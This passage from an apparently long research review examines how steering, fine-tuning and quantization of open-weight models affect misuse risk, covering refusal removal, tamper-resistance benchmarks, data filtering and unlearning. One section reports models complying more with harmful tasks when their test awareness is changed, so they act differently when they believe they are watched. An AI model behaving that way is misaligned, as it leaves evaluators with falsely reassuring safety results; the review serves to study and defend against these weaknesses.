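| Way of expressing it | 3.27 | 3.10 | 3.48 |
| Exact wording | 3.47 | 0.05 | 2.12 |

Steering matched prompting on the general trait, and the learned vector beat prompting on how the trait was expressed. When the target was an exact word, the difference-of-averages vector did no better than no steering. Steering seems better suited to changing a model's general disposition than to controlling specific content, which someone seeking detailed harmful instructions would need.

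*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used SteerScope, the broader of the two benchmarks, to test 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. The tests measured how clearly each reply expressed the target concept and whether the method worsened the model's fluency, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias or refusal behavior. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompting baseline without also causing more damage overall, with each kind of damage weighted equally.

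The trade-off is clearest for a method that Heyman and Vandeputte developed to imitate prompts. It replaces the fixed strength with one that depends on each token's activation:

*v*′ = *v* + *m* · max(0, *w*·*v* + *k*) · *d*

Training sets the vector *w* and the number *k* so that the push is large on some tokens and zero on others. Heyman and Vandeputte report that this method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. In SteerScope, the version that acts on every layer raised concept expression in Gemma-2-2B by 1.31 points out of 2, compared with 0.96 for prompting. But it lowered the replies' relevance by 0.48 points, while prompting lowered it by 0.11.

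Yang and colleagues also built each intervention with English examples and tested it on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In Gemma-2-2B, prompting kept all of its overall improvement, and the all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method kept 92 per cent. Steering with the difference between averages kept only 46 per cent. The concept usually still appeared in the other languages, but the replies became less relevant and less fluent.

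These benchmarks probably overstate how well prompting compares with steering for misuse. They mostly test behaviours that safety training doesn't discourage, such as enthusiasm or repetition, and a model trained to follow instructions will usually produce these when prompted. A model trained to refuse harmful instructions may not follow a prompt for harmful behaviour, but a steering vector doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. None of the three benchmarks compared steering with the best available prompt for producing harmful answers.

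### Persona vectors

Steering strength is a number, so users can adjust a trait such as sarcasm smoothly from slight to strong, which prompting doesn't allow. Like ablation, steering also takes up no room in the prompt.

Persona vectors apply steering to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated process can produce one from a plain-language description of a trait, again by taking the difference between two averages. If fine-tuning has given a model an unwanted trait, the textbook suggests steering with a negative strength, because this requires no further training.

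One group of researchers built ten persona vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension that psychologists use, and found that they could control several traits at once by adding vectors together.

A developer can also use the same vector to measure a trait without changing it, by tracking the dot product *v*·*d* during a conversation or across stages of training. A developer can instead prompt the model to describe its own character, but that description may not match its activations.

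### Steering awareness of being tested

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a request looks like a test. If they behave better when they write this, safety tests will make them look safer than they are. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Telling a model that a conversation is real may not help, since a tester could write the same thing. Steering can instead alter the model's internal signal that it is being tested, while the request stays the same.

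Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, studied three open-weight models with 32 billion parameters. They use "awareness" loosely, for what appears in a model's written reasoning, and do not claim that it resembles human awareness. A model judge marked the passages that mentioned a possible test, and the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the activations in those passages from others. They then added the classifier's direction to selected weights or subtracted it from them. This edits the weights, but its purpose is similar to that of adding a vector to the activations.

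The compliance test used 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript, each in two versions, one naming a real institution and the other an invented one. A model counted as complying if it filled in a request to a document-writing tool. The table also shows how often, on a separate set of harmful requests, the models' reasoning mentioned being tested.

| Model | Version | Mentioned being tested | Complied, real name | Complied, invented name |
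|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Original | 22.9% | 36.2% | 69.7% |
| | Less awareness | 0.0% | 28.8% | 53.0% |
| | More awareness | 54.7% | 56.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Original | 13.0% | 20.1% | 37.5% |
| | Less awareness | 0.0% | 41.8% | 68.0% |
| | More awareness | 64.2% | 22.2% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Original | 7.1% | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| | Less awareness | 0.0% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
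| | More awareness | 19.1% | 27.5% | 40.2% |

The edit reliably changed how often the models mentioned a test, but its effect on compliance depended on the model. Reducing awareness made Qwen3 about twice as likely to carry out the harmful tasks, which suggests thoughts of being tested had been restraining it. QwQ and the DeepSeek model showed the reverse pattern, complying more when awareness increased, perhaps because a test implies nobody will be hurt. In Qwen3, increasing awareness also raised compliance slightly, so awareness can't be the only thing the edit affected.

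The compliance results are limited because a completed tool request shows only that the model was willing to comply, and the document inside it might be useless. Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change in compliance when they used a model judge to score ordinary written replies.

Heidari and colleagues used ordinary steering. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or a test, and used the average difference in activations as the steering direction. In all six open-weight models they examined, at least one layer's activations along this direction distinguished test questions from real users' messages better than chance. But the models rarely mentioned being tested. On 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies showed no sign of it.

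Steering four of the models towards the test side made such remarks more common. A model judge scored the replies from 0 for no awareness to 3 for changing behaviour because of the test. The average score rose by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular. Steering the other way did not consistently lower the score, but the score was already near zero, so a reduction would have been hard to detect. Heidari and colleagues cite other 2025 work in which steering did make models act more as they would in ordinary use.

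If a model refuses less when its test awareness falls, an ordinary safety test gives it too favourable a score, so evaluators have reason to want more than prompt access. Lowering test awareness could also help someone who wants a less cautious model, though among the three models in the table it would have done so only for Qwen3.

### Steering as a hosted feature

Steering requires access to a model's activations while it runs, but the user doesn't need to have the weights. A host could keep the directions on its own servers and let customers choose the strength, as many services let them choose the temperature. Adding one vector per token takes very little compute compared with running the rest of the model.

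Customers wouldn't have to see the activations. Two of the methods Yang and colleagues tested use a separate network to produce the intervention from a written description of the target. A service built this way would accept a description and a strength setting. The host could reject descriptions of harmful traits and cap the strength, in addition to its usual controls.

Steering towards one concept can change others, so a host could not judge a vector by its description alone. Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which steering altered social bias, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. A host would need to test each vector for these effects with both short and long prompts. In the illustrative example, a shift of +2 leaves the unwanted behaviour at 7 per cent with an empty prompt, which might pass a safety check, but a customer could then raise it to 50 per cent with 27 demonstrations.

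A host could also steer against a behaviour without giving customers any control over the steering. With a shift of −2 in the same example, an attacker would need about 174 demonstrations instead of 85 to reach 50 per cent. Anyone running the model on their own machine could leave that protection out.

If a host already sells a steering effect for a model, that effect doesn't count as added risk, as with hosted fine-tuning. But someone with the weights can still choose steering directions and strengths that no host would approve, or make the change permanent, as Abdelnabi and Salem did.

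## Fine-tuning without restrictions

Someone who holds the weights can train a model on any data for as long as their budget allows. They may want it to stop refusing requests or to get better at something dangerous. Researchers have shown many times that a short, cheap training run can remove refusals. They know much less about how far training can raise a dangerous ability, because such experiments are expensive and few developers have published one.

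### What training can do that a prompt cannot

Fine-tuning on examples repeats one small step many times. The training program measures the model's error on a few examples, works out which small changes to the weights would reduce it, and makes them:

θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ)

θ stands for the weights and *L* for the error. The gradient, ∇*L*, points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the error. The number η sets the size of the step. In full fine-tuning, θ includes every weight in the model. In low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), it includes only the small correction matrices, so training needs much less memory.

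Low-rank fine-tuning removes refusals about as well as full fine-tuning and uses fewer computing resources. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 21 open-weight models and scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for replies that were more compliant, specific and convincing. After training on harmful examples, the average score was 0.82 with full fine-tuning and 0.81 with low-rank fine-tuning.

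Reinforcement learning works differently. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. If *R* is the score of an attempt *y* and *b* is the average score, the weights move in the direction

E[ (*R*(*y*) − *b*) ∇log P(*y*) ]

where P(*y*) is the probability that the model makes that attempt. Suppose a model solves a puzzle once in ten attempts, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then *b* is 0.1, the successful attempt gets a weight of 0.9, and each failure gets −0.1. The model becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did in the successful attempt.

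Prompting has no equivalent to training on thousands of reinforcement learning episodes. A prompt can include records of earlier attempts, but if each takes 20,000 tokens, a million-token prompt holds only 50. Demonstrations also have to come from someone who can already do the task, whereas reinforcement learning requires only a way to recognise success. A user without the weights can ask the same question many times and keep the best answer, but this doesn't make the model better at the next question.

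Some hosted services sell reinforcement learning, as Microsoft does for GPT-5. With open weights, developers can also reward behaviour that a provider would reject.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure US dollar computing budget. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers simulated the attacker by training a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system.

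The researchers focused on biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas that OpenAI tracks for severe risks. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from a worrying level and a little more training would not get it there. In biology, OpenAI rates a model's capability "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

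The researchers trained the model not to refuse by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They then trained a version for biology, combining the same rewards with specialised tasks and practice in using a web browser. The table compares this version with a helpful-only version of o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

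| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Better than all three, as was gpt-oss before the training |

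SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Taking the model's most common answer from several attempts at each question did not raise its score on the test of practical knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing requests and to the browser, which users can also connect to an unmodified model. The specialised training in biology therefore seems to have added less than the full difference between the scores before and after it.

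The cyber results were weaker. The researchers trained gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and tested it on held-out professional-level challenges. The model's score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points.

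The original gpt-oss never refused in these cyber tests, so training had no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The fine-tuned model didn't try to use it in 74 per cent of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on such general skills, and the extra cyber training barely improved them.

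Refusals played no part in the cyber test, so it measures almost directly how much training adds to prompting for a single model. The researchers could detect almost no gain from the training.

An attacker could also let the model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated the benefit with the formula

share of challenges solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

where *p* is the chance of success in one attempt and *k* is the number of attempts. If α = 1, the attempts are independent. A smaller α means that later attempts tend to repeat earlier mistakes. With *p* = 5 per cent, for example, solving 75 per cent of challenges takes about 27 attempts if α = 1 and about 730 if α = 0.5. For the professional challenges, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent. That may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own machine, but hundreds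 of attempts against a live system would make it hard to avoid notice.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open models but would not substantially advance them. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the fine-tuning method but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

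### Limits of the study, and tests of later models

Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same training. They acknowledge that their results therefore underestimate what an attacker could get from those models. The omission also makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it would if all four models had received the training.

Other limitations could make the estimate for gpt-oss itself too low. The training data covered only some of the relevant skills, and the cyber training included no previously unknown real vulnerabilities. The researchers used simple tools and did not teach the model the material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous work, so a good score does not prove that a model could help someone complete an attack.

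All the models in the comparison are from 2025, and AI has since advanced in both fields. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that AI has surpassed experts with doctorates on some benchmarks of capabilities relevant to biological and chemical misuse. It also reports that new models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. The zero scores in the simulated networks are therefore poor evidence about current models. The small effect of cyber training is also poor evidence, since a model with fewer general weaknesses might gain more from that training.

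The same agenda describes tests with harmful fine-tuning as uncommon. According to the Transformer opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss but did not present comparable evaluations. In early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

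In July 2026, Thinking Machines came closest to matching OpenAI's worst-case testing when it published its assessment of Inkling variants trained to comply with harmful requests. Training for compliance shows what a model can already do once it stops refusing. To estimate the worst case, a developer also has to train the model to be skilled in dangerous fields, as OpenAI did.

Tse and colleagues recommend requiring worst-case fine-tuning tests before any open-weight release. They argue that developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it rather than by how it behaves as released. In their account of the GLM-5.3 release, they describe evaluations by vetted security partners but do not say whether anyone retrained the model to make it harmful.

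Testing each release separately may also miss a gradual increase in risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open models could reach a dangerous level of capability even if each was only slightly more capable than the one before. Developers therefore need to measure each model's absolute capability as well as its improvement over existing models.

### Training a model to resist tampering

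A developer can't supervise what happens to downloaded weights, so any protection against fine-tuning has to be in the weights already. Tamper-resistant training tries to put it there. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model and adjusts the weights so that the attack works less well. The training minimises

*L*(θ) + λ · E[ *H*(*A*(θ)) ]

where *L* is the model's error on ordinary tasks, *A*(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, and *H* measures how harmful the attacked model is. The number λ sets how much ordinary ability the developer is willing to sacrifice for resistance. The obvious weakness is that a real attacker may use an attack the developer did not simulate.

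Another approach, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text lie at right angles to the original ones. This is meant to scramble the information that later layers would need to produce a harmful reply.

Developers of defences against harmful fine-tuning often report that their defences withstand thousands of training steps. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. The developers may have chosen attacks that were too weak, or training settings that did not suit the attack.

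Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make these tests more consistent. They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. They tested the models against six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data, and one attack that alters activations while the model runs. For each combination of model and threat, they ran an automated search of 40 trials to find the most damaging training settings.

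A result counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth. Without this rule, the search could choose attacks that made a model comply with requests but left it unable to give useful answers. One such attack lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 per cent.

All 21 models failed against at least one threat, and each model's highest harmfulness score after tampering was above 0.74. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. Even harmless fine-tuning raised the scores, so a company could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it for ordinary work. In smaller experiments, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct were about as easy to tamper with.

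TAR, which trains against simulated attacks, was the most effective of the five added defences. It lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45 to 18 per cent before any attack. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL, which builds on circuit breaking, gave some protection against harmless fine-tuning but almost none against malicious training.

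Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, to three models, and got similar results. No defence withstood the full attack, but some did much better against a deliberately weak attack that used little training and mostly harmless data. One defence, Booster, lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned it for this weak attack. A provider that screens customers' data faces something closer to the weak attack, so these defences may be more useful for hosted fine-tuning than for open weights.

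TamperBench compares tampered models with untampered ones, not with the best available prompts, so its scores do not measure how much risk tampering adds beyond prompting. It also covers only some of the ways to alter a model. Casper and colleagues list pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging models and quantization among other changes that can impair safeguards, and note that researchers have not adversarially tested tamper-resistant training against these changes.

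It is also uncertain how much protection a stronger defence would give. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that withstood ten times as much training as today's defences do could still be cheap to remove.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to remove the refusals. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the attacker has to teach it to the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested how much harder this makes the attack.

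*Deep Ignorance* trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched every document for terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent from a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents from the final stage and restore those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

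The researchers measured knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. A model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of the four answers. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall.

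O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breaking withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not bring back any of the filtered knowledge.

This is the strongest resistance to fine-tuning in any of these studies, but the attack was small compared with the one OpenAI assumed. Each run took about 17 hours on two processors and used about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the model's original training. An attacker with a seven-figure budget could train for far longer if they could find enough suitable text. The experiment shows that filtering can defeat a small attack, but it did not test how much a larger one would recover.

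Filtering had weaknesses against other attacks. Changing the activations while the model ran was surprisingly effective on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, but not when the model saw one answer at a time. O'Brien and colleagues think the attack may have improved the model's guessing rather than revealed hidden knowledge. They also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and further training on the false information often raised the filtered models' scores.

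### When a prompt can do more than fine-tuning

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question would be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered model did, even though fine-tuning on 300 million tokens had not given them the missing knowledge.

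Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Models protected this way did badly even when given the answer, but a little fine-tuning removed the protection.

| Safeguard | Prompt that contains the answer | Fine-tuning on related text | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Circuit breaking | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Holds | Holds | Fails |

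Whether prompting or fine-tuning works better depends on what stops the model from answering. If the model has learned the answer but refuses to give it, fine-tuning is usually more reliable. GPT-OSS-20B complied with few harmful requests even with 128 demonstrations in the prompt, whereas fine-tuning by OpenAI almost eliminated refusals in the larger GPT-OSS-120B. If the model never learned the answer, adding a document to the prompt can help more than fine-tuning. Someone with the weights can combine the two methods, and no defence in the study withstood both.

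The added risk from weights therefore depends on the safeguard. If a model is protected only by filtering, a hosted customer with the right document may do as well on these questions as someone who fine-tunes the model. The weights make a larger difference when the model also has circuit breaking, because removing that protection requires training that a provider could refuse to run.

The test probably overstates how much a document can help a model. Answering a question from an abstract mainly takes reading, which a person who already has the right paper could do without a model. Harder work might require the model to find several sources, notice when they conflict and fill in what they leave out. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of language models. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this in large models.

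On a hosted service, a model's ability to use supplied documents can even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could run a filtered model and give only trusted customers access to a database of the missing material. Other customers would get the model without that knowledge, but they could still paste in their own documents unless the provider screened for such material.

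### Why OpenAI's filtering seemed to have little effect

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with much less apparent effect. It removed some harmful material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology data sets. Wallace and colleagues tested whether this had weakened the model by training it and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model without the same reduction, not to refuse, and then comparing them. The two models performed similarly in general subjects, so o4-mini should have done better in biology if the reduction had worked, but it did not.

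Several differences could explain the conflict with *Deep Ignorance*. Halving the biology text still leaves plenty to learn from, especially for a large model, which may need fewer examples of each fact. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter could find and used much smaller models. They also mainly tested recall of specific facts, whereas several of OpenAI's tests involved troubleshooting, which may depend more on reasoning and general scientific knowledge.

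*Deep Ignorance* is the better-controlled experiment because its models had the same design and differed mainly in their training data. o4-mini and gpt-oss may differ in many other ways that hide the effect of filtering. But gpt-oss is much closer to the models that developers release, and nobody has shown that strict filtering works as well at that size.

Casper and colleagues conclude from these and other studies that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. It may be hardest to use in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that developers rarely disclose how much data they removed, which makes failures hard to explain.

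Wallace and colleagues suggest that if halving the biology text made so little difference, an attacker who restores it may not gain much either. They did not test this, and elsewhere in the study they say that restoring the filtered documents might make the model more capable.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) describes careful selection of training data as the safeguard that is hardest to remove after release. Developers are less certain that it limits what a determined attacker can do. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) lists as an open question whether filtering training data reduces the dangerous help a model can give once someone has fine-tuned it.

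## Quantization

Quantization rounds each weight so that it can be stored with fewer bits, which lowers the cost of running a downloaded model. That cost is already far below the seven-figure computing budget that OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss assumed an attacker would have. The rounding changes the weights slightly, which can affect how often a model refuses requests and can bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove.

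### Rounding and memory

Developers commonly store weights as 16-bit numbers. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software has to round. In the simplest method, it divides the weights into groups, lays an evenly spaced grid over each group and moves every weight to the nearest point:

Q(*w*) = Δ · round(*w* / Δ), with Δ = max|*w*| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

Δ is the distance between grid points, max|*w*| is the largest absolute value among the group's weights, and *N* is the number of bits. If max|*w*| is 0.8, Δ is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. A weight of 0.421 then rounds to 0.4 at 4 bits and 0.41875 at 8 bits.

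A model's weights take up (parameters × bits / 8) bytes. These are the figures for 100 billion parameters, with the number of 80 GB graphics processors needed to hold them:

| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | 80 GB processors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 200 GB | 3 |
| 8 | 100 GB | 2 |
| 4 | 50 GB | 1 |

Real files are a little larger because they also store each group's grid. A 16-bit step and a 16-bit offset for every 64 weights add half a bit per weight, which brings the 4-bit total to about 56 GB. The processor also needs some memory for the conversation.

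OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in a 4-bit format. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters, more than 90 per cent of which take 4.25 bits each. The file is about 65 GB and fits on one 80 GB processor. At 16 bits per parameter, it would be about 234 GB and need three such processors. The smaller model, with 20.9 billion parameters, runs in 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. Processors with 80 GB were already in use when gpt-oss came out, so neither model needs new hardware in late 2026.

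OpenAI did the later stages of training with the weights already in this 4-bit format, so the models learned to refuse in the form that users download. Third parties made many other 4-bit models by converting 16-bit originals, often without repeating the developer's safety tests.

### Who can run the model

Quantization affects risk mainly by letting more people run a capable model without a provider seeing their prompts. It rarely gives a model a new harmful ability.

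Prompting has no equivalent to quantization. Demonstrations in a prompt can change a hosted model's answers but not where it runs, and hundreds of them make each request more expensive. Quantization can increase the expected harm from a release by letting more people use the model, even if the 4-bit copy does slightly worse on every test. Compliance rates and capability scores don't measure this part of the added risk.

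The increase is probably small for well-funded attackers, who can buy or rent several processors anyway. Quantization matters more to people who have little money or who don't want to leave records with a cloud company. Some models are still too large for them to run, since a model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB at 4 bits, or seven 80 GB processors.

### Changes in refusals and general ability

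Researchers disagree about whether quantization weakens refusals. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. One test used 400 jailbreak prompts. Another used 562 harmful requests, each followed by the first few words of a compliant reply, to see whether the model would continue it. The table shows the percentage-point change after quantization in the share of replies that a model judge rated harmful or compliant.

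| Model | Jailbreak prompts | Reply already begun |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | −1.6 |

Only the changes of −10.3 and +6.2 points were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama's compliance fell from 45.0 to 34.8 per cent, but the quantized copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not better at recognising harm. For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya labelled a sample of replies by hand and estimated a larger increase of 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6.0 to 33.4.

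After the same correction, no 8-bit copy's overall rate differed significantly from the original model's. In the second test, 8-bit rounding still altered the wording of most replies and reversed the judge's verdict on 3 to 10 per cent of requests, but the reversals roughly cancelled out. Someone who looked only at individual replies could easily mistake these reversals for a loss of safety.

Kaya then tested whether any change of the same size would have the same effect as 4-bit rounding. Replacing the rounding errors with shuffled or random ones shifted the two affected models in both directions, averaging close to zero. Adding the real errors at half, full and double size produced steadily larger shifts, and reversing their sign appeared to reverse the effect. The shifts therefore came from the particular pattern of errors in each copy, so another 4-bit copy of the same model can behave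 differently.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found much larger losses in some of the 51 combinations of model and number format it tested. The six models had at most about 7 billion parameters. In one family of formats, versions with 4 to 8 bits changed the refusal rate by less than 3 percentage points, according to a model judge. But in nine of the 51 combinations, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points while a standard measure of text quality held steady or improved. Seven of those nine involved 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values.

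The two studies got different results even when they applied the same two sample-based methods to the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that the model refused harmful requests 21 to 23 points less often, while Kaya found no significant change in compliance from one method and a 5-point drop from the other. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreak prompts, which may explain part of the difference. They also tested separate copies, each with its own rounding errors. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that no single method was best for Llama and Mistral models at 4 bits.

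Inspecting a quantized model's internals doesn't yet establish whether it still refuses as the original did. In every quantized copy whose internals Kadadekar examined, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's, even where refusals had collapsed.

Quantization reduces general ability slightly at 8 bits and more at 4. Kaya measured how much probability each copy gave to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. The 8-bit copies were almost identical to the originals. With the main 4-bit format, the typical probability per token fell by about 4 per cent in Llama and 13 per cent in the two Qwen models. Kaya did not test the copies on practical tasks. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) scored two older 7-billion-parameter models on questions about material they had been trained on. One model's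 score fell from 55.2 to 54.1 at 8 bits and 48.2 at 4 bits, and the other's fell from 66.9 to 65.7 and 50.5.

If quantization accidentally removes a model's refusals, this does little to help someone who intends harm, because anyone with the weights already has more dependable ways to remove them. The loss matters more to people who download a 4-bit copy and assume that the original's safety tests still apply. Someone can also build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization, which endangers the model's users more than it helps them misuse it.

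### How rounding can undo unlearning

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Developers usually keep the changes to the weights small so that the model doesn't lose other knowledge. Quantization rounds the weights, which can erase such small changes. On a grid with a step of 0.02, an original weight of 0.421 and an edited weight of 0.414 both become 0.42.

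Whether an edit survives depends on its size relative to the step. In the earlier example, where the largest weight was 0.8, both weights become 0.4 at 4 bits, so the edit is lost. At 8 bits they become 0.41875 and 0.4125, so the edit remains. *QUAIL* (2026) also explains the failure as two weights falling into one bucket. An edit smaller than the step can still survive if the weight is close enough to the edge of its bucket to cross it. If weights are positioned randomly within their buckets, an edit of 0.007 crosses an edge 35 per cent of the time with a step of 0.02 and 7 per cent with a step of 0.1.

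Zhang and colleagues showed the effect in 2024 on two models, one trained on BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter novels. They tried six unlearning methods, four of which included a measure to protect other knowledge. With those four, the models kept an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge before 4-bit rounding and 83 per cent after it.

The results for one method on the novels show the pattern. The researchers gave the model the start of a passage and scored, from 0 to 100, how closely its continuation matched the book.

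| Model | Before rounding | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

The last row suggests that leaving material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, is safer in this respect, because rounding can't restore knowledge the model never learned.

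Models trained with the two methods that don't protect other knowledge recovered less of the forgotten material after 4-bit rounding, but these methods had destroyed the models' general usefulness. Of the two, only the one based on gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, left a model that still scored zero on the forgotten material after rounding.

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure for the news articles, a rise from 13 to 54 per cent. Its results for the standard methods are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so it is not an independent replication. The 54 per cent appears to compare the rounded, unlearned models with the original model before rounding. Compared with the original rounded to 4 bits, the rounded, unlearned models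 kept about 92 per cent on the same test of copied text. The first comparison shows how much of the original ability a user gets back, and the second shows how much of the unlearning the rounding erased.

Several researchers have since looked for unlearning methods that still work after rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) trained low-rank corrections instead of changing every weight, which allowed larger changes in fewer directions, and merged the corrections into Llama-2-7B before rounding it. In the best case, the 4-bit model scored 58.1 on knowledge it was meant to keep, compared with 50.2 after ordinary unlearning. With another unlearning method, scores on text the model was meant to forget stayed near zero.

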